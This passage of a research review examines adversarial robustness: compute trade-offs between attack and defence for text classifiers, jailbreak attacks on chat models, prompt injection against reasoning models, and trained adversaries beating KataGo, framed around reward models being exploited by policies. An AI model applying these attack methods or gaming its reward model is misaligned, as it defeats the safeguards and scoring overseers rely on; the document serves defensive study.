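1. Attack 200 training inputs, using the current version of the model, and add the results to a pool.
2. Draw 1,000 examples from the pool and the original data, with at most 800 from the pool. Recent attacks, and attacks that the model handles badly, are more likely to enter the draw.
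3. Train the model on these examples with their correct labels, and save a copy.

The attacks also grew stronger, from 8 search steps at the start of training to 64 at the end, because weak attacks soon stopped working.

Five rounds of adversarial training cut the attack success rate from above 90 per cent to below 20 per cent on several tasks, and further rounds cut it to below 5 per cent for models of every size. Accuracy on ordinary inputs usually stayed the same or improved. On the Spam task, an attack that used 0.0001 per cent of a Pythia model's pretraining compute succeeded half the time before adversarial training. It succeeded less than 10 per cent of the time after adversarial training that used 0.001 per cent of pretraining compute.

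Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training, and so fewer examples, to reach a given level of robustness. They needed more compute overall, because each round used much more. Models that started out more robust remained so, but the training did not widen the gap.

Comparing how much the models learned from each example is not entirely fair. To keep total compute similar, Howe and colleagues trained the largest Pythia model for 5 rounds and the smallest for 60, and the attacks grew from 8 to 64 steps over each model's full set of rounds. After five rounds, the largest model had trained on 64-step attacks, while the smallest had trained on none longer than about 13 steps. Larger models may have learned more from each example partly because their examples were harder.

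### Attacks that the defender did not train on

Defenders rarely know exactly which attack to expect, but robustness carried over to attacks that resembled the ones in training. Models trained against the gradient-guided search also resisted a version with twice as many steps as any used in training. They resisted the weaker beam search too, at every model size.

Training on weak attacks gave much less protection against strong ones. After training against random search, small Pythia models still failed on up to 75 per cent of inputs under the gradient-guided search, down from more than 95 per cent. Larger models gained less. Howe and colleagues suspect that, before this training, small models had not learned the simple lesson that odd text at the end of an input means nothing, which larger models already knew.

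Robustness also depended on where the attack put the added text, which was always at the end during training. When Howe and colleagues inserted it 90 per cent of the way through the input instead, large models kept most of their robustness, while small ones improved slowly or stopped improving. When they put it at the start, no model was reliably robust, although they ran this test only once. Size therefore helped the defence generalise, but only to attacks similar to those in training.

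The results for the attack that put its text at the start are the most worrying for reward models. That attack used the same search and changed only where the text went, whereas a policy that writes the whole answer can put an exploit anywhere and can also change the answer's style, length or argument.

### The offence–defence slope

Howe and colleagues estimated how much compute an attacker needed to succeed on 2 per cent of inputs against each saved copy of a model. They plotted this against the compute the defender had used for adversarial training up to that point, including the compute used to find the attacks. The slope of each line is the offence–defence slope.

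In the main comparison, with Pythia models on Spam, the slope was below 1 at every size, so attacks succeeded more often when both sides doubled their compute. The slopes were lower still when the attacker used a different search method or put the added text in a different place, so a defender who prepares for the wrong attack falls behind faster.

Attack compute is the compute used to fool the model on a single input, while defence compute covers all of adversarial training, which protects the model on every later input. Which side uses more compute in total therefore depends on how many inputs the attacker wants to change. If this number stays fixed, it does not affect the slope.

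For the same amount of defence compute, attacking a larger model took more compute. Howe and colleagues argue that if this trend continues, attacks on large enough models will eventually require more compute than the defence. They present this as a possibility rather than a prediction.

### How far to trust the extrapolation

Some of the shift in the defender's favour comes from how compute is counted. Suppose that a model ten times larger takes as many rounds to train and as many search steps to fool as the smaller one. Each round and step uses ten times as much compute, so both attack compute and defence compute rise tenfold. In the formula A = c · D^s, where A is attack compute, D is defence compute and s is the slope, this multiplies c by 10^(1−s). With the invented slope of 0.7 from earlier, c doubles, which is just enough for the defender to keep pace even though the larger model takes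 no more search steps to fool.

Howe and colleagues also plotted attack and defence compute as shares of pretraining compute, which removes this effect for Pythia. But larger Pythia models took more search steps to fool before adversarial training, so some of their advantage is probably real. Qwen2.5 models of different sizes took similar numbers of steps, so there is less reason to expect a real advantage for the larger ones.

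The measurements are also sparse. Howe and colleagues tested each saved model on 500 inputs, so a 2 per cent success rate means about ten fooled inputs on Spam and about seven on Harmless, where the models classified fewer inputs correctly before the attack. They interpolated between whole search steps to estimate when the attack reached 2 per cent success. The largest Pythia model had only five rounds of training, so its slope depends on very few points.

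A bug in their code sometimes undercounted the compute used to evaluate the 11.6-billion-parameter model. They corrected for it by hand in their Spam attack-scaling results, but do not mention doing so for the offence–defence comparison. If the error remained there, it most likely made the largest model appear to need less compute to attack than it did, and so understated the trend. Still, the bug affects the model that matters most for the extrapolation.

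The main comparison covers only the Spam task, although an appendix repeats it for IMDB, Harmless and Qwen2.5. Unlike reward modelling, spam classification is an easy task with clear answers. The defender also knew the attack in advance. The measured trends may no longer apply if a stronger search method appears or if policies find a kind of exploit that nobody trained against.

Better defences could also change the lines. Howe and colleagues note that some methods find attacks to train on with much less compute, by altering a model's internal activations instead of searching over text. These methods would reduce the compute needed for the defence and might improve its slope.

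### Expensive and cheap attacks

The choice of attack matters even more when an attacker can pick the one that needs the least compute. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much compute three kinds of attack needed to make Qwen2.5 chat models of three sizes answer half of a set of harmful requests. The table gives compute in trillions of operations per request, averaged over ten repeats.

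| Attack | 0.5B | 3B | 7B | Increase from 0.5B to 7B | Success on the 7B model within ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-guided search | 20.0 | 173.7 | 399.7 | 20 times | 73% |
| Rewriting by another language model | 15.5 | 33.9 | 38.9 | 2.5 times | 97% |
| Ready-made templates | 8.2 | 13.4 | 22.8 | 2.8 times | 94% |

Increasing model size gave a lot of protection against the compute-intensive gradient-guided search, but very little against the attacks that used less compute. A defender who tested only the gradient-guided search would conclude that the 7B model was 20 times harder to attack than the 0.5B model, but an attacker could use templates with about a seventeenth of the compute.

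Even the 20-fold increase comes mostly from each step using more compute. The largest model had about 15 times as many parameters as the smallest, and running the model under attack accounts for nearly all the compute in this search. That leaves a factor of only about 1.3 from the attack needing more steps. The attacks that use less compute are harder to interpret in this way, because the compute formulas also include an 8B model that checks whether each attempt worked. The checker adds the same amount of compute per attempt for every target, which hides part of the effect of target size.

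An attacker can also save compute by developing attacks on a smaller model. Attacks that Ehghaghi and colleagues developed on the 0.5B model succeeded on 15 per cent of requests when tried on an 8B model from the newer Qwen3 family. More search on the small model soon stopped raising the success rate. Policies might likewise save compute by learning exploits against a small reward model that also work on a larger one.

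Later training sometimes undid earlier gains. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared successive versions of Tulu 3, an 8B model. The version trained on human-approved demonstrations was the most robust, with templates getting an answer to 50 per cent of requests within ten attempts. This rose to 67 per cent after preference training with DPO and to 90 per cent after reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards. All three versions had the same number of parameters, so model size doesn't explain these differences.

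A version of Qwen3-4B given extra safety training on adversarial prompts in ordinary language shows the same problem as Howe and colleagues' transfer tests. Template attacks needed slightly more compute against it than against the original model, but the gradient-guided search succeeded on 67 per cent of requests, up from 36 per cent.

Ehghaghi and colleagues did not vary the amount of defence compute, so their results give no offence–defence slope. They also did not try attacks designed around a particular defence, which would probably have needed less compute. Their results concern refusals, and a model that refuses well may still be a poor judge of quality.

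### More reasoning at the time of judgement

A defender can also spend compute on each verdict instead of on training. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, 2025) tested this with o1-preview and o1-mini, two early OpenAI models that reason before they answer. Without training the models against the attacks, they varied how much reasoning they asked for and the attacker's resources, such as the length of the inserted text or the number of attempts.

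In one set of tasks, the model had to solve an arithmetic or mathematics problem and ignore a marked block of text that the attacker controlled. The attacker tried to make it answer 42, the right answer plus one, or seven times the right answer. Stronger attacks succeeded more often, but the success rate of any fixed attack using repeated examples fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. Instructions hidden in web pages also stopped working in most settings once the model had enough time to reason.

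Forty human testers tried to make o1-preview break OpenAI's content rules, without knowing how much reasoning it was using. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest of five reasoning levels and 22.6 at the highest, though the three levels in between differed little from one another. Prompts that had worked at other levels succeeded 36 per cent of the time at the lowest level and 19 per cent at the highest. Zaremba and colleagues collected only 20 successful prompts at each level, so small differences mean little.

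This looks more promising for the defender than adversarial training, because the extra reasoning works without any knowledge of the attack. But there were several exceptions:

- **Ambiguous rules.** When an automated attacker could reword a harmful request, it succeeded within a few attempts however long the model reasoned. It often removed the harmful intent and asked for general information, which the model's rules might allow.
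- **Too little reasoning to follow the attack.** Some attacks at first became more successful with more reasoning. Multiplying the right answer by seven takes some work, and a model that hardly reasoned did not manage it.
- **Attacks on the reasoning itself.** One prompt made o1-mini reason less and so fail more often, though it worked less well on o1-preview. Unusually long reasoning was also a bad sign. At all but the lowest setting, the 5 per cent of cases with the most reasoning had higher attack success than typical cases, apparently because the model was stuck in unproductive loops.
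- **Direct control of the model's internal inputs.** An attacker who could replace the numerical representation of the inserted text, without limits, soon succeeded nearly every time. Ordinary users of a model have no such access.

Ambiguous rules are the most important exception for reward models. Zaremba and colleagues claim only that more thinking time helps a model apply clear rules, as it helps a judge apply a clear law. People who compare two essays or two pieces of advice seldom have a clear rule, so much of a reward model's error may come from having learned the wrong standard, which longer reasoning will not correct. This may be one reason why reasoning judges did not consistently produce better policies in the experiments of Raychev and colleagues.

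*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) later found that smaller open models also became more robust with more reasoning, but only while attackers could not see that reasoning. When attackers could see it, more reasoning consistently made the models less robust. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the policy receives only the judge's score, so it cannot exploit the judge's written reasoning unless that reasoning enters the policy's training or input.

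*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra reasoning helps most when a model is already fairly robust, for instance after adversarial training. The paper's explanation is that a model can reason well about an attacked input only if the input resembles its training data. Less robust models also benefited when the attacks were weaker and changed the input less. If this holds for judges, adversarial training and longer reasoning would work better together than either alone, and an offence–defence slope measured for adversarial training alone would understate what a defender can do. None of these studies measured a slope for the combination.

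### Earlier results on image classifiers

Image recognition researchers had already asked whether compute alone could make a model robust. Their standard test uses CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, and lets an attacker change every pixel by an amount people barely notice.

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 320 classifiers on attacked images and fitted a curve to the best results at each level of compute:

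accuracy under attack = 50.86 · (training compute)^0.01.

With an exponent of 0.01, ten times as much compute multiplies accuracy by 1.023, which would raise 60 per cent to about 61.4 per cent. Reaching 70 per cent would take about five million times as much compute, but the exponent is rounded, and a small change in it would greatly alter this figure. The curve also describes only one set of training methods. Other groups had already reached 71 per cent, though Debenedetti and colleagues could not fully reproduce one of the published results they tried. When they added artificial training images, accuracy improved much more with compute.

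Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, modelled the amount and quality of data separately from model size. For perfect training images, the formula for the loss under attack was

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are fitted constants. However large N and D become, the loss never falls below E. The fit predicted that accuracy would level off at about 90 per cent, and that matching human performance would take about 10^30 operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 modern processors. By choosing N and D more efficiently, they raised the best published accuracy from 71.07 to 73.71 per cent.

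Bartoldson and colleagues then had three members of their team look at the 2,629 attacked images that their best model got wrong. In 727 cases the image no longer clearly showed its original class, and some showed a different class so clearly that people and the model both chose it. The attack had changed the right answer, so the test counted some reasonable answers as errors. The team estimated that people would classify only about 90 per cent of all the attacked images correctly, close to the predicted limit.

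A similar problem could arise in text, where a few added words can change which answer is better. Howe and colleagues guarded against this by designing two of their tasks so that added text could not change the correct label, and by checking samples from the other tasks by hand. With reward models, it is harder to tell an attack from a real improvement, because a policy that changes its answer to raise its score may also make the answer better.

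The image studies varied the defence against a fixed attack, so they cannot show how both sides scale together. They do show that returns to defence compute can be extremely poor, even on a simple task with a known attack. Text classifiers improved much faster under adversarial training, but Howe and colleagues tested gradient-guided searches of at most 128 steps, on tasks where people can easily see that the added text is irrelevant.

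### When the attacker is a policy in training

A policy has some disadvantages as an attacker. The gradient-guided search uses the classifier's gradients to tailor its text to each input, while a policy usually learns only from scores. Such searches also produce mostly gibberish, unlike anything a policy under a KL penalty would normally write. A reward model could therefore be easy to fool in Howe and colleagues' tests and still remain robust throughout an ordinary training run.

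In other respects, a policy is more dangerous than Howe and colleagues' attacker, which starts again on every input. A policy that finds an exploit in one answer can learn to use it in thousands of others. A spam filter is still useful if an attack works on 2 per cent of emails, but if 2 per cent of a policy's answers receive undeserved high scores, training makes such answers more common. This happened when a policy learned to write high-scoring gibberish in nearly every answer.

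The attack success rate excludes mistakes that the classifier makes before any attack. On Helpful, the Pythia models were wrong about nearly 40 per cent of pairs. An attack that searches for text to add does not use these errors, but a policy will learn to exploit them whenever they favour something it can produce.

Compute is also a less natural measure of the policy's effort. An outside attacker pays for each query to the classifier, so a larger classifier is a deterrent even if it takes just as many queries to fool. In a training run, the developer pays for both the policy and the reward model, and sets the number of training steps in advance. A reward model that costs ten times as much to run but fails after the same number of answers gives the developer no extra protection. The number of scored answers is a better measure for training runs, and by that measure some of the advantage larger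 models showed here would disappear.

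## Trained adversaries against superhuman Go programs

The clearest studies of an attacker that can reuse what it learns, as a policy in training can, come from Go. Researchers trained agents solely to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The agents won nearly all their games against KataGo, although amateurs could beat the agents. Later defenses added to KataGo made such agents harder to train, but new ones still won a large share of their games.

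### How KataGo chooses a move

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Connected stones of the same colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

KataGo's neural network has two main outputs. Its policy head gives a probability for each possible next move, and its value head estimates the chance of winning from the current position. The value head is a value model in the sense used earlier, and KataGo relies on it in positions that never came up in training.

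KataGo chooses a move by running a tree search. Each visit starts at the current position and follows a line of possible moves, favouring those that the policy head rates as likely or that have turned out well on earlier visits. When the line reaches a new position, the value head estimates the chance of winning from there, and the search adds that estimate to the running average of every move along the line. After the last visit, KataGo plays the move that the search favours.

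KataGo learns by playing against itself. Its policy head learns to predict which moves the search will favour, and its value head learns to predict who will win. The search improves on the policy head's first guess, so imitating the search makes the policy head better, which improves the next search.

### Why Go should favour the defender

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. Even without search, the version they attacked played about as well as a top-100 European player. With 4,096 search visits per move, it was much stronger than any human. It had also trained by self-play against an opponent always trying to win, so training should have exposed and removed any easily found exploit. In theory, an idealised form of self-play converges on a strategy that no opponent can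 exploit.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) add in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that an attacker in Go can make only legal moves, and that robustness does not require a program to give up ordinary strength. The rules also determine who won, so a defender who finds an exploit immediately knows how to label it.

Go is too complex to play perfectly, so KataGo was bound to have weaknesses, but nobody knew how much compute it would take to find one.

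### Training an adversary

Wang and colleagues froze a copy of KataGo, the victim, and trained a much smaller network, the adversary, to beat it. The adversary started with random parameters and learned only from positions where it was its turn to move, because learning from the victim's moves would have taught it to play like the victim.

The adversary used 600 visits of search before each move. An ordinary Go program searches as if its opponent would play the way it does, but the adversary's search used the victim's policy head for the victim's turns. Wang and colleagues therefore needed to be able to run the victim's network on any position, but they did not use its parameters or gradients.

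A randomly initialized adversary loses every game against KataGo, so it has little to learn from. Wang and colleagues therefore trained the adversary against early, weak versions of KataGo first, and moved to a stronger version each time the adversary's win rate passed a threshold. Once the adversary could beat the final version without search, they gradually increased the victim's search, up to 131,072 visits per move.

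The first adversary trained for the equivalent of 20 days on one V100, an older Nvidia GPU, using 0.13 per cent of the compute used to train KataGo. It won 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo played without search. It secured one corner and left a few stray stones in the much larger area KataGo controlled. KataGo then passed, the adversary passed too, and the game ended. Under the scoring rules KataGo had trained on, an area counts only if it contains no enemy stones, so KataGo lost nearly everything it had surrounded.

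This trick was easy to block. With just 8 visits of search, KataGo cut the adversary's win rate to 15 per cent, although the adversary still won 88 per cent of games when its own search simulated KataGo's exactly. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against this version.

Wang and colleagues repeated the training against the corrected KataGo. The second adversary took 2,223 GPU-days to train. They estimated this as 14 per cent of KataGo's training compute, and Tseng and colleagues later estimated it as 10 per cent. The second adversary exploited a weakness that was much harder to remove.

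### Capturing a ring

The second adversary first builds a small group in an area where KataGo is strong. KataGo surrounds it with stones that join into a ring, and the adversary then surrounds the ring from outside. As *Adversarial policies in Go* describes, KataGo has many chances to save the ring. Capturing the small group inside would usually be enough, since that group has few liberties and cannot escape. But KataGo plays elsewhere until the adversary fills the ring's last liberty and captures the whole ring, which decides the game.

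For most of the game, the value head typically estimates KataGo's chance of winning at above 99 per cent. The estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

The adversary won all 1,048 games against KataGo without search and 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against KataGo with 4,096 visits. With a million visits per move, KataGo still lost 82 per cent of 50 games. With ten million, which takes more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer, it lost 72 per cent of 50.

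Other Go programs share KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but the adversary's search was still predicting KataGo's moves rather than its actual opponent's, and an ordinary player of its strength would have won no games. Timbers and colleagues (2022) had separately trained an adversary against a private replica of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program whose training method KataGo follows. Wang and colleagues report that this adversary won 90 per cent of games against the replica without search and 65 per cent when the replica used 800 visits. They estimate that the replica with 800 visits played at least as well as a top-200 professional, and perhaps better than any human.

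### Winning without playing well

Wang and colleagues had human amateurs play the adversary, and the amateurs won. KataGo beats any human, so if general strength decided every game, KataGo would also beat the adversary. But the adversary beats KataGo, so it must be winning through something specific to KataGo rather than by being a better player.

More efficient use of training compute alone can't explain the adversary's wins over KataGo, because the adversary loses to amateurs whom KataGo beats. A better training method might produce a stronger player than KataGo with a tenth of the compute, but that player would also beat amateurs.

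More search did not help the adversary either. Its win rate was highest at 128 to 600 visits per move and may have fallen beyond that, although a strong player normally benefits from looking further ahead.

People can also learn the attack. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, studied the adversary's games and used its method without a computer's help. According to *Human games*, he won 14 of 15 games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on an online Go server, and 6 of 9 against Leela Zero with 4,096 visits. He also beat the KataGo bot after giving it nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would win virtually every game against any opponent.

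### Why the network misjudges rings

KataGo's developer suggested that the network estimates a group's safety using a local rule that fails on large rings. KataGo used a convolutional network, in which each layer combines information only from neighbouring points. To count a large group's liberties, such a network has to pass partial counts from stone to stone, layer by layer. This works if the group has ends, but on a ring the count can travel all the way round and include the same liberties again, so the group seems safer than it is.

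A network could learn a better rule if its training games contained enough rings. *Go has been un-solved* estimates that large rings that are not already safe for some other reason arise in fewer than 0.1 per cent of games. Self-play therefore does little to correct a rule that fails only on these rings.

The developer gives a fuller account in a comment on the forum post *Beyond the Board*. Fights around a ring involve an enormous number of combinations of ring size, the state of the group inside, the number of liberties on each side and other factors. Ordinary fights vary as much, but self-play explores them fairly well. What the network learns from them does not seem to carry over to rings, which leaves many separate errors. An adversary needs only one of these errors, and finding one removes the incentive to search for others.

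Wang and colleagues looked for the error inside the network by comparing two positions that differed by a single stone, one with a complete ring and one with a broken ring. The network's internal activity was similar up to layer 25 and then differed strongly in a few channels of layer 26. KataGo's later training on ring positions changed the same channels in a similar way. This shows where the network responds to rings but does not explain what it computes there.

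Two tests count against the idea that convolution itself is to blame. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* reports no improvement from networks whose layers each covered a wider area. But those networks were trained on old KataGo games, which may have passed on the same error. Tseng and colleagues ran a cleaner test by training a new network, which had no convolutions, on its own games.

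### Training on known attacks

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08 per cent of its training games from positions in which a ring attack was under way, and they later raised the share to a few tenths of a per cent. By May 2023, the original adversary was losing every game in a 50-game test against a version with only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days, and it won 47 per cent of games against that version with 4,096 visits. It still captured rings, but in a slightly different way.

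KataGo continued this training, and Tseng and colleagues attacked the December 2023 version. They report that further training raised the old adversary's win rate against it from zero to 92 per cent, using 8 per cent as much compute as the defence. They do not say how much search the victim used in those games. With 4,096 visits, the victim lost 65 per cent of games to their retrained ring adversary.

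They also found a different weakness in the same version. They trained a second adversary, starting from an early copy of the original that had not yet learned to capture rings. This adversary got KataGo to give away two stones for no reason. KataGo predicted that it would then recapture, but a rule against repeating an earlier position made that move illegal. KataGo's network receives information about this rule as an input, but the developer found that its outputs in these positions did not change with the rule, probably because the rule almost never matters.

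In February 2024 KataGo's developers added examples of both attacks to its training. The ring adversary's win rate against the May 2024 version fell to 3 per cent, and the other adversary won none of 200 games. Tseng and colleagues then trained the 2023 ring adversary for another 293 GPU-days, and it won 75 per cent of games against the new version with 4,096 visits. Its win rate was still rising when they stopped training.

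Whether the attack took more compute than the defence depends on what counts as defence. All of KataGo's training between December 2022 and May 2024 took about 18,400 GPU-days, and the last 293 GPU-days of attack equal 1.6 per cent of that. But most of that training was on ordinary games. If games from the special positions took about as much compute as others, the defence itself probably used fewer than 100 GPU-days, less than the attack that broke it.

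### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Tseng and colleagues next tried a more systematic defence. They trained a 2022 KataGo network against the original ring adversary until the network's win rate stopped improving, then trained the adversary against the hardened network, and repeated this for nine rounds. In each round the KataGo network played 18 per cent of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself.

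With 256 visits, each new victim soon beat the adversary it was training against in more than 95 per cent of games. It also beat the adversaries from earlier rounds. The nine defence phases took 282 GPU-days in total, while the nine attack phases took 5,114. A defender who already has an attack to train on can therefore block it with a small fraction of the compute needed to find it. But a defender who wants to stay ahead also needs the compute to find the attacks first.

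After the ninth defence, Tseng and colleagues trained one more adversary in the series. It won 59 per cent of games against the final victim when the victim used 4,096 visits, and 42 per cent when it used 65,536. The adversary's training compute was 26 per cent of the victim's, but this figure is hard to interpret because both totals include the compute for the original adversary and the first eight rounds of attack. The last round of attack alone took 1,005 GPU-days, or 3.6 per cent of the victim's total.

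Two adversaries from outside the series also played the final victim. The first began from the early copy of the original adversary and used about 5 per cent of the victim's compute. It won 81 per cent of games when the victim used 512 visits, by building rings full of stones that the victim could capture on its next move. The second began from the finished original adversary, used 9 per cent of the victim's compute, and won 91 per cent of games against the victim at 512 visits. When the victim used 4,096 visits, it lost only 4 per cent of games to the first adversary and 5 per cent to the second.

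Every adversary in the series captured rings, though the size of the ring and the shape of the group inside it varied. These differences hardly matter to a human player, who can defend against every variation in the same way, but the network seems to have learned each one separately, as KataGo's developer would expect.

Nine rounds may also have been a weak test of the method. Tseng and colleagues ran short of compute, so in rounds five to eight the adversaries never trained against victims with more than 64 visits, and three of them did poorly, leaving the next round's victim only a weak attack to learn from. The training also reduced the victim's ordinary strength. With 4,096 visits each, the original KataGo network won 66 per cent of games against the final hardened one.

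### A different kind of network

For their third defence, Tseng and colleagues replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can relate any two parts of the board directly. They trained it from scratch on its own games for 563 GPU-days. They estimate it reached the level of top human players with 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals.

The original ring adversary won 2.5 per cent of games against a transformer-based Go program with no further training. After retraining, it won 78 per cent against the transformer with 65,536 visits. Transformers can therefore have the same weakness as convolutional networks, which makes self-play a more likely cause than convolution. A larger transformer might still avoid the weakness.

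The compute figures for this attack are a poor guide to how much compute such an attack needs. The adversary used more than four times as much training compute as the victim transformer, mostly because its total includes the training of the original adversary it started from. The retraining alone took 409 GPU-days, nearly three quarters of the compute used to train the victim.

The table gives Tseng and colleagues' figures for the main attacks. Each adversary's compute includes the compute used to train any earlier adversary it started from.

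| Victim | Adversary | Adversary's compute as a share of the victim's | Adversary's win rate (victim's visits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | Original ring attack | 10% | 97% (4,096); 72% (10 million) |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 13% | 47% (4,096) |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 13% | 65% (4,096); 27% (65,536) |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Two-stone gift | 6% | 91% (512) |
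| KataGo, May 2024 | Retrained ring attack | 9% | 75% (4,096); 56% (65,536) |
| After nine rounds | Last in the series | 26% | 59% (4,096); 42% (65,536) |
| After nine rounds | Outside the series, from the early copy | 5% | 81% (512); 4% (4,096) |
| After nine rounds | Outside the series, from the finished adversary | 9% | 91% (512); 5% (4,096) |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attack | 467% | 78% (65,536) |

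### What more search achieved

More search always helped the victim, but how much it helped varied greatly between attacks. The effect can be compared using log odds, which Howe and colleagues used for text classifiers. For the original attack, each tenfold increase in KataGo's visits roughly halved the adversary's odds of winning. For the ring attacks on the December 2023, May 2024 and nine-round victims, each tenfold increase divided the odds by about 3.8, 2.0 and 1.8 respectively. If the odds halve with each tenfold increase, an adversary that wins 97 per cent of games would still win about half of them after KataGo had increased its search 100,000-fold.

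The two adversaries from outside the nine-round series were far more fragile. Eight times as many visits cut one adversary's odds of winning by a factor of about 100 and the other's by about 190. The gift attack also weakened with more search, which KataGo's developer attributes to its short length. The consequences follow only two or three moves after the mistake, so a modest search will reach them. In a ring attack, the value head can be wrong until just before the capture, and a search that stops before the capture averages many wrong estimates.

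Tseng and colleagues compared the strongest adversaries with a copy of the victim limited to a fixed amount of search. The victim had to increase its search more to beat the adversaries than to beat the copy. Adding search is thus an inefficient defense against these attacks, which amateurs can answer correctly almost every time without computer search.

Repeated defence seems to have made search more useful to the victim against attackers that had not trained through the whole series. The original adversary was also trained in stages, and it worked well against KataGo with millions of visits. Neither of the two adversaries from outside the series achieved this against the hardened victim. Training the first of them to succeed against 1,024 visits instead of 256 took slightly over four times the compute, mainly because the victim's extra search made every training game use more compute.

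These runs were too unpredictable to show that the hardened victim is safe at high visits. The original adversary made little progress for several hundred GPU-days and then suddenly found a strategy that worked. An adversary that has stopped improving may be close to a similar breakthrough or may never have one. The compute used in a successful run is therefore only an upper limit on what an attack requires, and we can't infer a lower limit from runs that failed.

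### Newer versions of KataGo

Tseng and colleagues' attacks appear to be the latest published, and KataGo has changed considerably since. In May 2024, the KataGo project released a larger and stronger type of network, which Tseng and colleagues did not attack because doing so would have required changes to their software. The project has since released transformer networks. AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, claims in its announcement *Transformers are here* that these networks misread complicated fights less often, but the announcement does not report a test against a trained adversary.

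In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo by two games to one after receiving a two-stone handicap, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). He had studied the program for months. The newspaper describes his play in the deciding game as calm and focused on territory, and it mentions no exploit like the ring. In ordinary play, then, the best human player needed a two-stone start to win narrowly, whereas Pelrine could give a KataGo bot nine stones and still win by capturing a ring. The versions and playing conditions differed, but the gap is far too large for those differences to be the main explanation.

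It is unknown whether the ring attack would work on the newest networks. The earlier vision transformer was much weaker and had far less training, so its failure does not show that the newest networks would also fail.

### From Go to reward models

Tseng and colleagues argue that if robustness is this hard to achieve in Go, it will probably be harder in less orderly settings. The argument has some force for reward models because the attacks work in much the same way. Like the adversary in Go, a policy in reinforcement learning makes repeated attempts against a frozen scorer and needs no access to its parameters. The scorers also fail for similar reasons. KataGo's value head learned from games that KataGo played against itself, and a reward model often learns from answers written by an early version of the policy. Both can be very accurate on data like their training data and badly wrong about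 positions or answers that seldom appear in it.

Such an error can go unnoticed even in a widely used program. Professionals and enthusiasts had played against KataGo and used it to analyse their games since 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited the ring error before their adversary did. Reward models receive much less scrutiny of this kind, so high accuracy on ordinary comparisons is weak evidence that they will withstand optimisation, as the experiments with judges also suggested.

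New attacks are easier to label in Go than in reward modelling. When an adversary wins with a new trick, the result of the game automatically provides a correct label, and KataGo can generate as many more examples as training requires. A reward-model developer who finds a suspicious answer needs someone to judge whether it is bad, and people may disagree. Methods for hardening reward models therefore have to solve a labelling problem that Tseng and colleagues did not face, and even without that problem their defences did not generalise well.

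In other respects, the Go adversary has more freedom than a language-model policy. It starts from random play and has no penalty for strange moves, while a language-model policy starts from sensible text and often trains under a KL penalty. That difference may matter less than it seems. If an exploitable ring arises in one ordinary game in a thousand, a player who produced a ring every time but otherwise kept to its usual style would have a KL divergence of only log 1,000, or 6.9 nats, from its usual play. Best-of-N reaches that distance with about 2,700 samples. The adversary's actual play is much stranger than this, since even amateurs beat it, but Pelrine's wins show that the exploit also works for a player who otherwise plays well.

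The starting point also affects which kind of improvement comes first. The adversary could have raised its win rate by learning to play Go well, but that would probably have taken as much compute as training KataGo, ten times what the exploit took. A policy that already writes good answers can often gain reward by making them a little better, and exploiting the reward model's errors may become easier than that only later. Gao and colleagues' curves, in which gold reward rises before it falls, are consistent with this. A developer can stop optimizing near the peak, but KataGo has no similar option to end a game when its opponent starts to build a ring.

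The Go studies provide less evidence about scale. Wang and colleagues beat a 40-block network with a 6-block one, so a small attacker can defeat a much larger victim. But neither team varied the victim's size while holding its training fixed, and KataGo's successive versions differ not only in size but also in design, amount of training and exposure to attacks.

The compute shares also don't show the offence–defence slope, which is how fast attack compute must rise as the victim's does. An attack that uses 10 per cent of the victim's compute gives the attacker a large lead at one point, but that lead could grow or shrink as the victim's compute increases. The closest available comparison is between the KataGo versions of 2022 and May 2024. The victim's training compute rose 1.9-fold and the adversary's total rose 1.7-fold, while the adversary's win rate with 4,096 visits fell from 97 to 75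 per cent. The attacker would have needed more compute to restore the old win rate, perhaps enough for its growth to match or exceed the victim's. Wang and colleagues thought it plausible that much more adversarial training would eventually make KataGo exploitable only with an impractical amount of compute. No one has yet tested this by running a series of attacks at equal win rates.

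## Attempts to harden reward models

KataGo's defenders countered every attack they knew of, but newly trained adversaries still beat it. A fair test of a hardened reward model therefore needs a new search for attacks on the finished model. Researchers have tried retraining reward models on fresh labels, averaging several of them, training them on attacks, adding a detector, and editing the layer that produces the score. Most of these methods reduced exploitation or let a policy train longer before its quality fell. Few tests covered more than one size of reward model, and few used a kind of attack that the defence was not designed for.

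### Retraining on the policy's latest answers

As a policy trains, its answers drift away from those the reward model learned from. A developer can pause training, collect comparisons of the new answers, train a new reward model and then resume. Gao and colleagues worked out how much this should help by extending their curve for reinforcement learning, R = d(α − β log d), where R is the gold reward and d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy.

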